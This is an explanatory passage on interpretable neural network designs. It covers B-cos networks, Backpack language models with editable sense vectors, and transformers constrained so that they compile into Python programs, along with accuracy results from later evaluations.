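B-cos networks take a different approach to depth, explaining one prediction at a time. Böhle and others introduced them in *B-cos Networks* (2022). A unit with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 computes

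$$|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,(w \cdot x)$$

With $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. A larger $B$ shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For example, with the input (3, 4) and $B=2$, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) is aligned with the input and outputs 5, the same as with $B=1$. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so its output falls from 3 to 1.8.

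A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input vector, and it reaches that limit only when the unit's weights point in exactly the same direction as the input. Training the network to produce a strong output for the correct class therefore pushes the weights in every layer to resemble the patterns they respond to.

For a given input, the extra factors are just numbers, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. A stack of $L$ layers then collapses into one matrix:

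$$y = W_L(x)\cdots W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

In a B-cos network, each pixel's contribution to the output can be calculated exactly, however deep the network is. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graphs, notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten as matrices in a similar way, but those matrices don't generally match patterns in the input. It describes B-cos networks as competitive in vision and language. *B-cos LM* (2025) adapts language models already trained in the ordinary way.

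The matrix $W(x)$ changes with every input, and computing it requires running the network. It shows how much each pixel contributed to the output for one image, but not how the layers produced those contributions or what they would be for another image. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, which rewrites even an ordinary transformer as a single input-dependent operator. With 1,000 tokens and 1,000 residual channels, that operator has a trillion entries, so a single exact formula isn't necessarily readable.

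### Backpack language models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, made only the last step of the model readable. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed "sense vectors", usually 16, which don't depend on context. The model represents position $i$ as a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far, and a matrix $E$ turns this sum into scores for the next word:

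$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad p(\text{next word}) = \mathrm{softmax}(E^\top o_i)$$

The vector $C(x_j)_\ell$ represents sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$, and multiplying it by $E^\top$ shows which words that sense promotes. For example, one sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", and another promotes "settled". Context sets the weights $\alpha_{\ell ij}$, which are never negative, so it determines how strongly a sense counts but can't change which words the sense promotes.

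Editing a word's sense vector once can therefore affect every context in which the word appears. In the Backpack, sense 10 of many job titles carries gender stereotypes. Hewitt and colleagues used prompts such as "My CEO said that" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "he" and "she", dividing the larger by the smaller. Setting sense 10 to zero lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning the reduction for each job lowered it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the job's word vector lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. The prompts were simple, and the researchers can't explain why the Backpack was less biased to begin with.

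They also replaced the part of each "MacBook" sense that promotes "Apple" with one that promotes "HP". The model then wrote about the MacBook as an HP product in otherwise ordinary sentences, though the paper gives only a few samples.

An ordinary transformer computes the weights, and the sense vectors add parameters on top of it:

| Backpack | Transformer | Perplexity on web text | Accuracy on a grammar test |
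|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million parameters | 30 million | 31.5 against 34.4 | 75.6% against 77.8% |
| 100 million | 70 million | 23.5 against 24.5 | 76.2% against 80.4% |
| 170 million | 124 million | 20.1 against 20.2 | 76.3% against 81.9% |

The largest Backpack needed 37% more parameters for about the same perplexity. As the models grew, the Backpacks' advantage on web text shrank and their deficit on grammar widened. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't test larger models and say it is uncertain whether the design scales. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the design to Chinese characters.

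Stacking isn't a problem for the sense vectors, because the model adds them only once, at the end. But the transformer that computes their weights is as opaque as any other. To handle "not good", it has to detect the negation and give less weight to the positive senses of "good", and the sense vectors don't show how it does this. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is.

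### Transformers that turn into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted every layer. They constrained a transformer so tightly that a program can translate the whole model into Python. The rules are:

- The residual stream holds separate named variables, such as the token and its position. Every component reads particular variables and writes its result to a new one, so nothing overlaps.
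- An attention head compares two variables using a table. For each value of the first, the table gives the one value of the second to look for. The head then copies a variable from the nearest match.
- A second kind of head counts the matches instead.
- An MLP is a lookup table with an entry for every combination of its inputs.

Gradient descent can't choose between separate variables directly, so training starts with mixtures and sharpens them by lowering a "temperature". If a head scores one variable 1 point above another, then ignoring the random noise that training adds, the mixture is 58% to 42% at a temperature of 3, and almost entirely the first variable at 0.1.

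On a toy task, the model had to recall which number had followed a letter earlier in a sequence. It learned a two-step program that was right every time. One head copies the previous token to each position, and the other looks for a number preceded by the current letter. The programs for five of seven standard exercises with short inputs got more than 99% of tokens right. The worst program, which lists letters from most to least frequent, got 75.7%.

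Ordinary transformers did better on most of the exercises, except those based on counting. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the programs fell behind by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case. The programs did better than a small ordinary transformer at finding names in news sentences, with an F1 score of 76.1 out of 100 compared with 70.5. Giving each word its most common label scored 66.2.

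Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated such tests and also counted how often the whole answer was right:

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

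Better training data, more attention heads and a different training length together raised accuracy on addition to 76.3%, but the sharpening itself lowers accuracy. At one point in training, an addition model that still used mixtures got 90.5% of answers right, while the code extracted from it got 14.2%. This fits Friedman and colleagues' view that training is the main difficulty, since they could write correct programs by hand for many tasks on which training failed.

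Having the code helped Lee and colleagues find a fault that sampled tests had missed. One program, which counts how often each number occurs in a list, scored 100% on its test set but answered 6 when given seven 4s. They could see from the code that it had counted to seven correctly, but "7" wasn't among its possible answers because no training example had needed it. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers. Few other methods in this field allow such a complete check, but the task is very small. For a slightly harder task, an automated verifier took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours.

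Larger programs were harder to read here too. Friedman and colleagues found a mixture of sensible steps and brittle shortcuts in a sorting program of about 300 lines. Each frequency-ranking program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace individual errors, such as a correct count that pushed the final score towards the wrong answer, but they couldn't recover the overall ranking algorithm.

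Newer work aims for shorter programs. *Weights to Code* (2026) trains a similar constrained transformer, then searches for compact formulas that reproduce its components. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) drop the constraints. They rewrite small ordinary transformers as programs after training and remove whatever isn't needed. They often recovered simple programs from models that worked on longer inputs than they were trained on. So for tasks of this size, a transformer may learn a readable algorithm without these constraints.
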